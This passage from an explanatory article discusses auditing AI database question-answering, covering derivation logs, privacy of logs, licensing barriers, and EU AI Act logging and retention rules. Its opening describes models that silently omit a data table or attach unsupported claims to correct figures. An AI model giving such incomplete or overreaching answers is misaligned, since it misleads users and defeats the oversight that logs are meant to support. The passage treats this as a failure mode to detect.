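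Omissions are hard to find for a similar reason. Suppose someone asks whether a company has any safety violations, and the model searches the table of fines but not the table of warnings. The log won't mention the warnings table. An employee who knows the database might notice the omission, but an outsider probably wouldn't know that the table exists.

A correct number can also appear in a misleading sentence. For example, Nasir and colleagues count the English healthcare providers that met a waiting-time threshold. If a model adds that this "shows waiting times are improving", the number still has a complete derivation, but the query didn't cover earlier periods. Even a system that returns exact official figures, such as StatGPT, can have this problem. Marking which words came from the query result would help readers see which parts of the sentence go beyond the evidence.

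### Who can read the logs?

Detailed logs can contain a lot of private information. A doctor's question may describe a patient, and a derivation can reveal data that the answer only summarised. If an average covers two salaries, anyone who reads the full derivation learns both.

An organisation can restrict access to the records or replace names with codes, though this may make the records less useful to an outsider. Saving a checksum instead of the result gives little protection for a short answer such as a nationality, because anyone could compute the checksum of every nationality and look for a match.

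Licences can also be a barrier. Lunyakin couldn't republish the benchmark's questions and evidence, so the published files include a program that rebuilds the data from the original source and compares it with saved checksums. An outsider can repeat the test without getting the data from Lunyakin. This works only if the original data is available, and a company's private database usually isn't available to outsiders.

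### What EU law requires

Under the EU AI Act, high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, which gives the text, the logs must help to identify risks and major changes to the system, and to monitor it in use. The law sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd:

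- when each use started and ended
- which reference database the system searched
- which input led to a match
- who verified the result

For other high-risk systems, the logs must make the system as traceable as its purpose requires. Article 12 doesn't mention query text, snapshots, derivations or the sources of individual facts, and it doesn't require that answers can be rerun. A regulator could decide that a particular system needs some of these. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, recommends versioned data with unique identifiers. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are insufficient when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. No court has adopted this proposal for applying the law.

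None of these logging duties applies yet. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them, as National Law Review reports. The dates now in force come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, an unofficial copy of the law, and from the amendment's official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database:

| High-risk systems | Date |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring, education or credit assessment | December 2, 2027 |
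| Systems in regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery | August 2, 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | By August 2, 2030 |

Other systems already in use before the rules apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The Commission can also limit the logging requirements for systems in some regulated products if other EU law gives at least the same protection. A tool that answers questions about films wouldn't normally count as high-risk, while one that a bank uses to assess loan applicants probably would.

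Under the AI Act, providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. Data protection law still applies, so the Act doesn't give companies a general right to keep personal data indefinitely.

Article 12 doesn't give the people affected a right to see the logs. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can request documentation through the authorities that supervise AI systems. The EU's AI Office can inspect the records of companies it supervises.

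A company that keeps logs for only six months may delete them before a dispute is resolved. noyb's complaint about a wrong date of birth was still pending well over a year after it was filed. The AI Office can order a company under its supervision to keep the data and documents the Office needs, but an order won't recover logs the company has already deleted.
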